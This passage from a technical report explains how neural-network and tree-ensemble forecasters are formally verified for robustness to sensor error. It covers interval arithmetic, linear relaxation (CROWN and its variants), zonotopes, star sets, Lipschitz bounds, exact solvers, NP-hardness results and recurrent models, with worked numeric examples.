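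Interval arithmetic's overestimate can grow quickly over a forecasting horizon. When the load forecaster uses its first forecast to predict the second hour, interval arithmetic treats that forecast as an independent number that can be off by 4.8 MW, and gets a limit of 9 MW instead of the correct 5.4 MW. By the fourth hour, its limit is about 33 MW, while the correct one is 4.89 MW.

Convolutional forecasters have the same problem because neighbouring filter positions read some of the same data. Suppose a filter takes 24 hourly readings, each off by at most 2 MW, and computes the 23 changes between them, which a later layer adds up. The sum equals the last reading minus the first, so it can be off by at most 4 MW. Interval arithmetic treats the changes as independent, each off by up to 4 MW, and so gives a limit of 23 × 4 = 92 MW for the sum.

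### Linear relaxation and back-substitution

The remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the steering example, Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, keeps the formula x + 2y and gets the correct range. But when a unit's input can be either positive or negative, ReluVal uses plain numbers for that unit. In the two-input network, x1 − x2 is such an input, so ReluVal would return [0, 3] again.

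CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps a formula even there. It encloses the unit between two straight lines. A similar method called DeepPoly does the same. For a ReLU whose input h lies between l and u, there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and its output is 0.
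- If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and its output is h.
- If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and αh ≤ relu(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l) for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. It and the two lower lines, 0 and h, enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

The verifier then works backwards from the forecast. To find a lower limit, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. It repeats this one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. In the two-input network, x1 + x2 is always positive, so that unit needs no relaxation. The other unit has l = −1 and u = 1, which gives relu(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Therefore

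y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5.

The right-hand side is a linear forecaster, so the dual-norm rule gives its worst case over the box. It is 1.5 at the clean input and can fall by 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1, to 0.5. For the upper limit, setting α = 0 in the lower line gives y ≤ x1 + x2, which is at most 3. Linear relaxation therefore gives [0.5, 3]. This is tighter than the interval result, but the lower limit is still below 0.8, so the verdict remains "unknown".

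The same steps work for other perturbation sets. If the errors lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 instead of the box, x1 − x2 stays within about 0.71 of zero. The method then gives the bounds [0.86, 2.71], which are tight enough to prove the tolerance of 1.2.

Linear relaxation takes more computation than intervals because the lines for each hidden neuron depend on its limits l and u. To find these limits, the verifier treats each neuron in turn as if it were the output and works back to the inputs. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the computation grows as m²n³, whereas one ordinary run of the network takes about mn² multiplications. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues bounded image classifiers with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

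The lines can also enclose smooth units such as tanh, for which CROWN uses chords and tangents of the curve. On inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the chord lies below tanh and the tangent at 0.5 lies above it, and the two lines are never more than 0.094 apart. In the experiments, smooth units added about 20% to the running time.

### What one unstable neuron costs

Tracking the dependence between the neurons raised the lower limit from 0 to 0.5. The remaining gap, from 0.5 to the true minimum of 1, comes entirely from the one unstable neuron. At the input (0.5, 0.5), x1 − x2 is zero and so is its ReLU, but the upper line allows a value of 0.5 there. In general, the gap between the line and the ReLU is largest when the neuron's input is zero, where it equals −lu/(u − l).

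Stable neurons cause no such loss. Around a clean input of (2, 0.8), both units stay on for every allowed error, so the forecast is exactly 2·x2 and linear relaxation finds its true range, [0.6, 2.6]. Interval arithmetic still gives a wider range, [−0.4, 3.6], because the dependence problem can occur even when every neuron is stable.

The looser a method's bounds, the less sensor error it can certify. If each input can be off by up to r, where r is at most 1, the two-input forecast around (1, 1) changes by at most 2r. Linear relaxation bounds the change by 3r, and intervals bound it by 4r. With a tolerance of 1.2, the property holds for errors up to 0.6, but linear relaxation proves it only up to 0.4 and intervals only up to 0.3.

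### Optimizing the slopes

CROWN chooses the slope α of each lower line by a rule. It takes 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. The smallest area doesn't always give the best limit on the forecast. Consider a network with the same hidden units but a different last layer:

y = relu(x1 + x2) + 2·relu(x1 − x2).

Its true range over the same box is [1, 4]. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, so the lower bound becomes 3·x1 − x2, which can fall to 0. With α = 0.5, the lower bound is 2·x1, which never falls below 1. CROWN therefore gives [0, 4], while α = 0.5 gives the exact range. Intervals give [1, 5] here, so a poor slope can make the lower limit from linear relaxation looser than the one from intervals. A verifier can safely compute both and keep the tighter limit on each side.

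α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient steps, resetting any slope that leaves the interval from 0 to 1. Every slope in that interval gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop at any step and still have a proof. The price is a full backward pass for each step, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which describes DeepPoly as the special case with no steps and every slope fixed at 0 or 1.

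An alternative is linear programming, which finds the best possible limit for a given set of triangles. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can be one or two orders of magnitude faster and can even give tighter limits. A linear program keeps the hidden neurons' limits l and u fixed, whereas α-CROWN adjusts the slopes in early layers, which also tightens l and u for later layers and so makes the later triangles smaller.

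None of this helps with the original two-input network. Its upper limit of 3 is already exact. Its lower limit depends only on the upper line of the unstable unit, and the slope of that line is fixed. The best lower limit the triangle allows is 0.5, so proving the tolerance of 1.2 requires another method, such as treating the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2 separately.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers push a set of values forward through the network. One such set is a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by an error term between −1 and 1. The two-input box becomes x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 1 + 0.5·e2. The method writes both hidden neurons in terms of the same e1 and e2, so it keeps track of how they depend on each other.

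An unstable ReLU needs a new error term. The verifier encloses the unit between two parallel lines and replaces relu(x1 − x2) with 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.25 + 0.25·e3. The forecast becomes

y = 1.75 + 0.25·e1 + 0.75·e2 − 0.25·e3.

Its range is 1.75 ± 1.25, or [0.5, 3] again. Each linear layer multiplies the centre and every vector by W, so the method takes roughly as much computation as running the network once for each error term. Every unstable neuron adds a term.

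A star set also has a centre and vectors, but its coefficients can be limited by any set of linear inequalities, not only to the range from −1 to 1. Pal and colleagues use star sets for their convolutional battery and engine models. A linear or convolutional layer transforms the centre and the vectors, adds its constant b only to the centre, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier can add a new coefficient with three inequalities that describe the triangle itself rather than a strip between parallel lines. It then solves two linear programs to find the lowest and highest forecasts. For the two-input network, this also gives [0.5, 3], because the triangle is the same.

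Star sets are more useful when the perturbation set includes inequalities that link the errors in different inputs. Suppose slow sensor drift can shift x1 and x2 by up to 0.5 each, but the two shifts can differ by at most 0.2. Then x1 − x2 stays between −0.2 and 0.2, the triangle shrinks, and the range becomes [0.9, 3]. This proves the tolerance of 1.2 for drifting sensors, although the proof fails for the full box.

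In Pal and colleagues' tests on a laptop, verifying one window of the battery model took about 0.7 seconds when a single value was uncertain and 21 seconds when 30 were. With all 150 values uncertain, it took 36 seconds for noise of 1% and 92 seconds for noise of 5%. The extra time at 5% noise probably came from neurons that the larger noise made unstable.

### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant K limits how fast the output can change anywhere:

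|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ K‖x' − x‖.

A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the product of the layers' norms is a valid K. For errors in a box, a layer's norm is its largest row sum of absolute weights. Both layers of the two-input network have norm 2, so K = 4. An error of 0.5 can move the forecast by at most 2, so the forecast stays within [0, 4]. K doesn't depend on the clean input, so a user can compute it once and apply the same limit to every window.

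Most of the looseness comes from multiplying the norms, which assumes that the errors one layer amplifies most are also the ones the next layer amplifies most. The smallest valid K for this network is 2, which would give the exact range, [1, 3]. Finding it means checking the slope for every possible combination of on and off units, and the number of combinations can double with each added unit. Euclidean norms do better here than the box norms, limiting the movement to 1.41, slightly less than linear relaxation's 1.5, but this advantage comes from the network being tiny. With 96 readings, a Euclidean ball that contains the box has a radius almost ten times the error in each reading.

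On larger networks, methods based on Lipschitz constants have performed much worse than linear relaxation. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lip, which bounds the constant only near the given input and so should be tighter than a product of norms. CROWN certified box errors almost four times as large as Fast-Lip did on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits, and about 20 times as large on a seven-layer classifier of small photographs. Fast-Lip was somewhat faster on the digits but slower on the photographs.

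For the two-input network and its box, the results and main costs are as follows.

| Method | Range of forecasts | Smallest tolerance it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of box norms | [0, 4] | 2 | One norm per layer, computed once |
| Intervals | [0, 3] | 2 | About two runs of the network |
| CROWN | [0.5, 3] | 1.5 | Grows as m²n³ |
| α-CROWN | [0.5, 3] | 1.5 | A backward pass for each gradient step |
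| Zonotope | [0.5, 3] | 1.5 | About one run for each error term |
| Star set | [0.5, 3] | 1.5 | Two linear programs for each output |
| True range | [1, 3] | 1 | – |

Verifiers entered in competitions use several of these methods. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which builds on linear relaxation, came first in the 2026 competition. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, came third, and NNV, which uses star sets, came fifth. Agate, which relies on plain intervals, came last of 13 tools, partly because a bug spoiled its counterexamples. The ranking reflects more than the bounds, since most of the tools also split problems into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that came ninth, doesn't split. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the problem.

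### Two limits for every forecast step

Gowal and colleagues write a property of the outputs z as a linear condition, cᵀz + d ≤ 0, that must hold over the whole perturbation set. A tolerance on one step of a forecast needs two such conditions:

z_t − (f_t(x) + ε) ≤ 0 and (f_t(x) − ε) − z_t ≤ 0.

A 24-hour forecast therefore needs 48 limits, an upper and a lower one for each hour. The best slopes for one limit may be poor for another, so α-CROWN may have to optimize the slopes separately for each limit.

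For a classifier, the verifier instead bounds margins, which are the right label's score minus each wrong label's score. It must show that every margin is positive, so ten labels need nine margins. The scores can vary widely as long as they vary together. Suppose the right label scores 3h + 1 and a wrong one scores 3h, where h can be anything from 0 to 1. If the verifier bounds the scores separately, the right score can be as low as 1 and the wrong one as high as 3, so the bounds don't prove that the right label always scores higher. If it subtracts the scores first, the margin is always 1. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the subtraction into the network's last layer.

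Merging helps when the specification limits a difference between forecast steps. For example, subtracting first helped with the load forecaster's predicted rise from one hour to the next. Merging doesn't help when the specification sets a tolerance on a single step, because there is only one output to bound.

One side of a forecast can also be harder to verify than the other. In the two-input network, even intervals prove that the forecast never exceeds 3.2, and only the lower side is in doubt. That proof is enough for someone who worries only about forecasts that are too high, but not for a utility that fears underestimating demand.

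A user may also want to know the smallest tolerance that a verifier can prove. A bounding method gives this directly from the range it computes, but some verifiers only check whether a given limit holds. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used such a verifier on networks that predict generator settings or voltages from the demand across a power grid. Each predicted value must stay between a minimum and a maximum, and they search for the smallest provable limit on the worst violation by repeated halving. If the verifier proves a limit, they try a smaller one, and if it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, they try a larger one. They report only the smallest limit that the verifier has proved, so a timeout can make the result larger than necessary, but it is still valid. The same search would work for a forecaster's tolerance.

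## What does an exact answer cost, for neural networks and for tree ensembles?

The best bounds on the two-input network, [0.5, 3], left the tolerance of 1.2 undecided because of one unstable neuron, relu(x1 − x2). A complete verifier settles the question by treating the neuron's two states separately. The forecast is 2·x2 when the neuron is on and x1 + x2 when it is off. Both formulas stay between 1 and 3 on the box, which proves the tolerance of 1.2. A tolerance of 0.9 fails because it allows only forecasts from 1.1 to 2.9, and the input (1.5, 0.5) is a counterexample with a forecast of 2 − 1 = 1.

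Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 can produce about a million cases and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Exact methods differ mainly in how they avoid examining most of these cases.

### Satisfiability solving

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats verification as a search for a counterexample. It lists the conditions a counterexample would have to meet and looks for values that satisfy all of them. If none exist, the property holds. The search extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities that cannot represent a ReLU by itself. Reluplex therefore gives each ReLU one variable for its input, h, and another for its output, v, and temporarily allows values that violate v = max(0, h).

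To check the lower side of the 1.2 tolerance, Reluplex would look for an input in the box with y ≤ 0.8, where y = x1 + x2 − v and h = x1 − x2. The search could go like this:

1. Simplex finds x1 = x2 = 0.5 and v = 0.2, which gives y = 0.8. But h is 0, so v should also be 0.
2. Reluplex tries to repair the mismatch. Lowering v to 0 raises y to 1, which is too high. Raising h to 0.2 means raising x1 to 0.7, and y is again 1.
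3. After several failed repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into h ≤ 0 with v = 0, and h ≥ 0 with v = h. Neither case has a solution, so the forecast never falls to 0.8.

With a tolerance of 0.9, Reluplex searches for a forecast below 1.1. The first repair in step 2 gives one, at x1 = x2 = 0.5, so Reluplex never has to split.

Splitting ReLUs only as a last resort greatly reduces the search. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They split a ReLU only after repairing it five times, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. Proving one property on 41 of the networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and the search timed out on the other four. That is an average of about 37,000 splits per proof, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states.

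Verification time also rises steeply with the size of the perturbation set. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that errors of up to 0.01 could not change the network's advice, and about four hours to prove it for errors of up to 0.1.

Longuet and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on their satellite networks. Katz, Huang and colleagues introduced Marabou in 2019 as the successor to Reluplex. It accepts more kinds of network than Reluplex and can work on several cases in parallel.

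In practice, an "exact" method may not give a strict proof. Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but its implementation rounds numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable ReLU with four constraints and one binary variable, a. If the input h lies between l and u, the output v must satisfy

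v ≤ h − l(1 − a), v ≥ h, v ≤ u·a, v ≥ 0, with a equal to 0 or 1.

When a = 0, the last two constraints force v to be 0, and the second then requires h ≤ 0. When a = 1, the first two force v to equal h, and the fourth requires h ≥ 0. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because its output is always h or always 0.

In the two-input network, h = x1 − x2, l = −1 and u = 1, and the solver minimizes x1 + x2 − v. It first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the four constraints to the triangle used in linear relaxation. The minimum is 0.5, at x1 = x2 = 0.5 and a = 0.5. Since a must be a whole number, the solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1. The minimum is 1 in both cases, so the exact minimum is 1.

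This method directly computes the largest possible change in a forecast. If the solver stops early, its relaxations still give a valid upper bound on that change, and the worst input it has found gives a lower bound. The perturbation set can be a box or any other set defined by linear inequalities. A Euclidean ball requires a solver that also handles quadratic constraints.

The solver's running time depends heavily on l and u. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, eight simple problems on the aircraft networks. It solved three and timed out after four hours on each of the others, while Reluplex solved all eight in 93 seconds or less each. Tjeng and colleagues later used tighter limits on each neuron, and their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on classifiers of handwritten digits. When they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, −M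 and M, the average time per image on one classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that had the same layout of 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable neurons and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. Part of the difference came from labels that the verifier could rule out in advance, a shortcut that isn't available for a forecaster.

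Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, applied this encoding to networks that classify a power grid's state as safe or unsafe. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, then applied it to networks with numerical outputs, which is closer to forecasting. Their networks have three layers of 50 ReLUs and predict how much each power station should generate, given the demand at each point of the grid. Every demand could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum, so the result covers the whole operating range, not just inputs close to a single point.

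The largest violations of the grid's limits were on average 6.7 times as large as the worst among 100,000 sampled cases. Tightening the neurons' bounds took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving the programs took another 1.4 minutes. Finding the largest gap between the network's prediction and the true optimum was harder because the program also had to include the conditions for optimality. On the two largest grids, the solver had not finished after three hours.

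These figures may not be exact guarantees, because Venzke and colleagues fixed a neuron as on or off if it stayed in that state in all 100,000 samples. They fixed more than half of the neurons this way. A neuron that never switched in the samples might still switch for some other demand, so the true worst case could be larger than the one reported. Tjeng and colleagues fix a neuron only after proving that it is stable.

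### Branch and bound on a GPU

Mixed-integer solvers already use branch and bound, but they bound each case with a linear program, which is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU). *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses bound propagation, which a GPU can apply to many cases at once. The verifier bounds the output over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is too loose, it splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases and bounds each one. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again.

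Ordinary bound propagation can give loose bounds here because it ignores the condition that defines each case. In the earlier variant of the two-input network, y = relu(x1 + x2) + 2·relu(x1 − x2), which becomes y = 3·x1 − x2 when x1 ≥ x2. The smallest value of this formula over the whole box is 0, at (0.5, 1.5), but that point doesn't satisfy x1 ≥ x2. The true minimum for this case is 1.

β-CROWN includes the condition by subtracting β(x1 − x2) from the formula, where β is zero or positive. Since x1 − x2 is never negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the result, so any minimum found this way is still a valid lower limit. The formula becomes

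(3 − β)·x1 + (β − 1)·x2.

With β = 0, the limit over the box is 0. It rises to 0.5 with β = 0.5 and to the exact value of 1 with β = 1. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for its slopes, and can adjust β and the slopes at the same time.

The verifier can use the same technique to detect impossible cases. Suppose one split requires x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and another requires x2 − x1 ≥ 0.2. No input meets both conditions. Subtracting β times (x1 − x2) and β times (x2 − x1 − 0.2) from the formula adds 0.2β to it, so the lower limit grows without bound as β increases, and the verifier can drop the case.

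On a standard set of image classifiers, Wang and colleagues report that their verifier was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. A user can also stop it early and keep the weakest limit among the remaining cases, which is valid for the whole set. According to Ladner and colleagues, the current α,β-CROWN tool combines methods, using mixed-integer programming for smaller networks with limits on each neuron from α-CROWN.

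A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. This works for smooth units such as tanh, which have no on and off states, and it suits perturbation sets in which only a few readings vary. However, it can take more cases than splitting neurons. In the original two-input network, the verifier needs four boxes to prove the 1.2 tolerance if it halves the input ranges and applies linear relaxation, but two cases if it splits the neuron.

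### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but a method that always found counterexamples quickly, whenever they exist, could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

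The argument translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Katz and colleagues' version had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. Their simplest construction has one hidden layer and one output:

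- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not C" becomes 1 − c.
- Each input adds |x − ½| to the output, which two ReLUs can compute. This reaches its maximum, ½, only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
- Each clause subtracts a penalty. For "A or B or not C" it is relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 0 if any part of the clause is true and 1 if every part is false.

With n variables, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If each clean input is ½ and can be off by up to ½, the clean output is 0. A verifier that can tell whether the output can rise by n/2 can therefore also tell whether some assignment satisfies every clause.

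The second step of the construction fixes one of the gaps. The original network was meant to reject inputs that were not close to 0 or 1, but its test accepted every value between them. Setting x to ½ could therefore appear to solve an impossible puzzle that requires X to be both true and false. In the repaired network, the output for that puzzle can rise by at most 1/6, less than the ½ that would signal a solution.

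The other gap concerned checking a counterexample quickly, which is possible only if it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange start from the on or off state of every ReLU instead of from the input. Fixing those states makes the network linear, so a linear program can find an input with a manageable number of digits. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, regardless of the number of inputs.

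The hardness result applies even to networks with one hidden layer and one output, so an engineer cannot avoid it by choosing a simple forecaster. But it is a worst-case result, and a particular trained forecaster may be easy to verify. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, the verifier failed to finish within 20 minutes on only 0.31% of images for a classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, but left about 16% of images undecided for one with just 500 ReLUs, about 300 of them unstable. An engineer therefore cannot predict from a forecaster's size whether an exact proof will finish.

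An exact verifier returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. A counterexample is always short, but a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and no known method can always shorten it.

### Gradient-boosted trees

Many forecasting models are not neural networks. A gradient-boosted tree ensemble, for example, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that practitioners often prefer tree ensembles for tabular data. A forecasting window can be written as a table row, with one column for each past reading and others for the weather and the calendar.

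A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the latest reading is below 5, and ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed number. The results along the path limit each input to an interval, so every leaf corresponds to a box of inputs. A verifier can easily find the exact worst case for a single tree by taking the largest and smallest values among the leaves whose boxes overlap the perturbation set.

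With several trees, the leaves must also be compatible with one another. Suppose a forecaster adds two trees that both test a reading x:

| | x below 5 | x at least 5 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Second tree | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Forecast | 18 | 22 | 22 |

Adding the two trees' maximum outputs gives 28, but no reading x produces that total, because the first tree reaches its maximum only when x is at least 5 and the second only when x is below 5. The true maximum is 22. Suppose the meter shows 4.8 and can be off by 0.5. The forecast is 18 and can rise by at most 4, which is within a tolerance of 5. The bound of 28 would allow a rise of 10, so it can't prove that the tolerance holds. Interval arithmetic loses precision in neural networks because it also bounds each part separately, even when no single input produces all those extremes.

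A tree's forecast can jump when a reading crosses a threshold, whereas a ReLU network's forecast changes continuously. If a tree splits at 5, for example, it might forecast 18 for a reading of 4.99 and 22 for a reading of 5.01. However accurate the meter is, an error can move the forecast by 4 when the true value is close enough to 5, so no tolerance below 4 can be guaranteed there. Between thresholds the forecast is constant, so its slope is zero and can't guide an attack.

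If only one reading can be wrong, finding the exact answer requires no special software. A model of 100 trees with seven tests each has at most 700 thresholds for that reading, which divide its range into at most 701 intervals. Running the model once in each interval gives the exact worst case. If the 700 thresholds are spread evenly over ten uncertain readings, there are 71¹⁰ combinations of intervals, or about 3 × 10¹⁸, and finding the worst case requires a more efficient search.

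Verification of tree ensembles is also NP-hard, and the translation from 3-SAT is simpler than for neural networks. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the trees' outputs can reach the number of clauses only if the formula can be satisfied. The tests in the trees turn each input into a yes or no, so the construction doesn't need an extra step to force inputs to 0 or 1.

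### Exact search over the leaves

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program. Each test gets a binary variable, which every tree that uses the same test shares. Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables of a tree must add up to 1. For the two trees, let p be 1 if x is below 5 and 0 otherwise. The program then maximizes

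10·A + 20·B + 8·C + 2·D,

where A = C = p and B = D = 1 − p. It gives 18 for p = 1 and 22 for p = 0. When a reading has several thresholds, further constraints keep the answers consistent. For instance, a reading below 5 must also be below 7.

The whole-number requirement matters when trees combine several tests. Suppose one tree outputs 1 when two yes-or-no tests agree and 0 otherwise, and another outputs 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Their sum is always 1. But if the solver can set both tests to ½, each tree can split its weight between its two leaves worth 1, and the sum appears to reach 2. To correct this, the solver has to try yes and no separately.

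*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats the problem as a graph search. Every reachable leaf is a node, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. Each possible forecast corresponds to a clique (a set of nodes all joined to one another) with one leaf from each tree. In the two-tree example, the only cliques are 10 with 8 and 20 with 2, so the largest total is 22.

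Checking overlaps in pairs is enough, because if every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group has a point in common. This isn't true of all shapes, since any two sides of a triangle meet at a corner but no point lies on all three.

For large ensembles, the clique method can give up some precision to save time. It divides the trees into groups, solves each group exactly, and adds the group maxima. Suppose we add a third tree to the example that outputs 6 if x is below 5 and 1 otherwise. The three separate maxima add up to 34. Solving the first two trees together gives a maximum of 22, and adding the third tree's maximum of 6 gives 28. Solving all three together gives the true maximum, 24. Every stage produces a valid upper limit, so the verifier can stop as soon as the limit is low enough.

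*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) describes a search that chooses leaves one tree at a time. For each partial choice, the search adds the best compatible leaf from every remaining tree, which gives an optimistic total. In the three-tree example, starting with the leaf worth 10 gives 10 + 8 + 6 = 24, and starting with the leaf worth 20 gives 20 + 2 + 1 = 23. The search follows the first option, completes it at 24, and can stop because the second cannot exceed 23. On a larger model, the highest optimistic total is a valid upper limit at any moment, and each completed choice is a forecast that the model can produce.

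Recent work lets verifiers answer more kinds of questions about trees. Quantitative verification, for example, measures how much of the input space violates a property. When the meter shows 4.8 and can be off by 0.5, the two-tree forecaster breaks a tolerance of 3 for readings from 5 to 5.3, which make up 30% of the allowed range. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) applies this approach to sensitivity, or how changes in selected inputs affect the output. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues presented a sensitivity verifier in 2025.

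*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) studies glitches, which are small regions where the output jumps and then jumps back. A forecasting model with a glitch might predict 18 for a reading of 4.9, 22 for 5.0 and 18 again for 5.1. A tolerance of 5 would allow this, even though a steady rise in one reading should rarely make a forecast jump up and down.

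## What changes when the forecaster is recurrent or uses attention?

Many forecasters predict several steps ahead by using each forecast as an input to the next. Recurrent networks do something similar internally by carrying a memory from one reading to the next. In both cases, a verifier must bound the same calculation many times in a row, and a small overestimate at each step can grow until the final bound is useless. Transformers are difficult to verify because their main operation, attention, multiplies quantities that all depend on the altered data.

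### Forecasts fed back as inputs

Without its small third term, the load forecaster becomes

y(t+1) = 1.5y(t) − 0.7y(t−1),

where y is now the load's deviation from its usual level, in megawatts. Suppose the two latest readings, y(0) and y(−1), have errors a and b of up to 1 MW each, and the utility applies the rule 24 times to forecast a whole day.

Under the rule, the effect of these errors oscillates and shrinks by about 16% a step on average. Its growth factor per step, g, solves g² = 1.5g − 0.7, and the solutions are complex numbers of size √0.7, or about 0.84.

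Interval arithmetic gives the opposite picture. Because it treats y(t) and y(t−1) as independent, the minus sign becomes a plus in the rule for their radii:

r(t+1) = 1.5r(t) + 0.7r(t−1).

The growth rate g now satisfies g² = 1.5g + 0.7, which gives g ≈ 1.87. The interval nearly doubles at every step, even though the forecaster is stable.

The growth disappears if the verifier writes each forecast in terms of the original errors. The first forecast moves by 1.5a − 0.7b. The second moves by

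1.5(1.5a − 0.7b) − 0.7a = 1.55a − 1.05b,

which is at most 2.6 MW. Intervals give 1.5 × 2.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 4 MW, because they miss that the error a enters twice with opposite signs. Over a day, the two calculations diverge as follows.

| Hours ahead | Largest true movement (MW) | Interval limit (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 49.5 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 2,143 |
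| 24 | 0.05 | about 4 million |

Zonotopes and back-substitution both keep such linear relations. If the rule is a neural network, the relations are only approximate, because the verifier has to relax some neurons at every step. But it can track each relaxation error as a separate term, which later steps then damp like any other error. If each step of this rule adds at most 0.1 MW of relaxation error, the separately tracked errors never add more than about 0.93 MW to the limit, however long the horizon is.

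A forecaster that outputs its whole horizon in one pass has no feedback of this kind, but the part that processes the input window may still be recurrent.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

A simple recurrent network reads the window one step at a time and updates a list of memory values h:

h(t) = relu(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b).

A recurrent network applies the same weights W, U and b at every time step. To verify it, one can unroll it by making a copy for each time step and connecting the memory of each copy to the next. The result is an ordinary feedforward network, so the usual methods apply.

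However, the unrolled network can be very large. Unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1)·n neurons (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020, *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*). A forecaster with 64 memory units that reads a week of hourly data would unroll to 64 × 168 = 10,752 units. Because exact verification scales badly, Jacoby and colleagues consider unrolling practical only for small networks and short sequences.

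Bound propagation can process a longer unrolled network, but its bounds get looser with every time step. How much looser depends on where in the input window the perturbation lies. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) cut images of handwritten digits into seven slices, had a recurrent network read them in order, and looked for the largest perturbation they could certify in each slice. It was smaller for the early slices than for the late ones, because the approximation error from an early slice passes through every later step.

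The load forecaster is most sensitive to its latest reading, as were the time-series foundation models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Certificates from a verifier that is loosest on the oldest readings could misleadingly make those readings look the most dangerous.

### Bounding the gates of an LSTM

Many recurrent forecasters are long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and its previous output:

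c(t) = σ(f)·c(t−1) + σ(i)·tanh(g)

h(t) = σ(o)·tanh(c(t)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, c is the memory and h is the output. The gate σ(f) sets how much of the old memory to keep, σ(i) how much new information to add, and σ(o) how much of the memory to pass on. The values f, i, o and g are linear functions of x(t) and h(t−1).

An altered reading changes both factors in each product, so a verifier needs bounds on a function of two inputs, such as σ(x)·tanh(y). The verifier encloses the function's surface between two planes, just as it encloses a ReLU between two lines. Ryou and colleagues point out that the surface is neither convex nor concave and that no formula gives the best planes.

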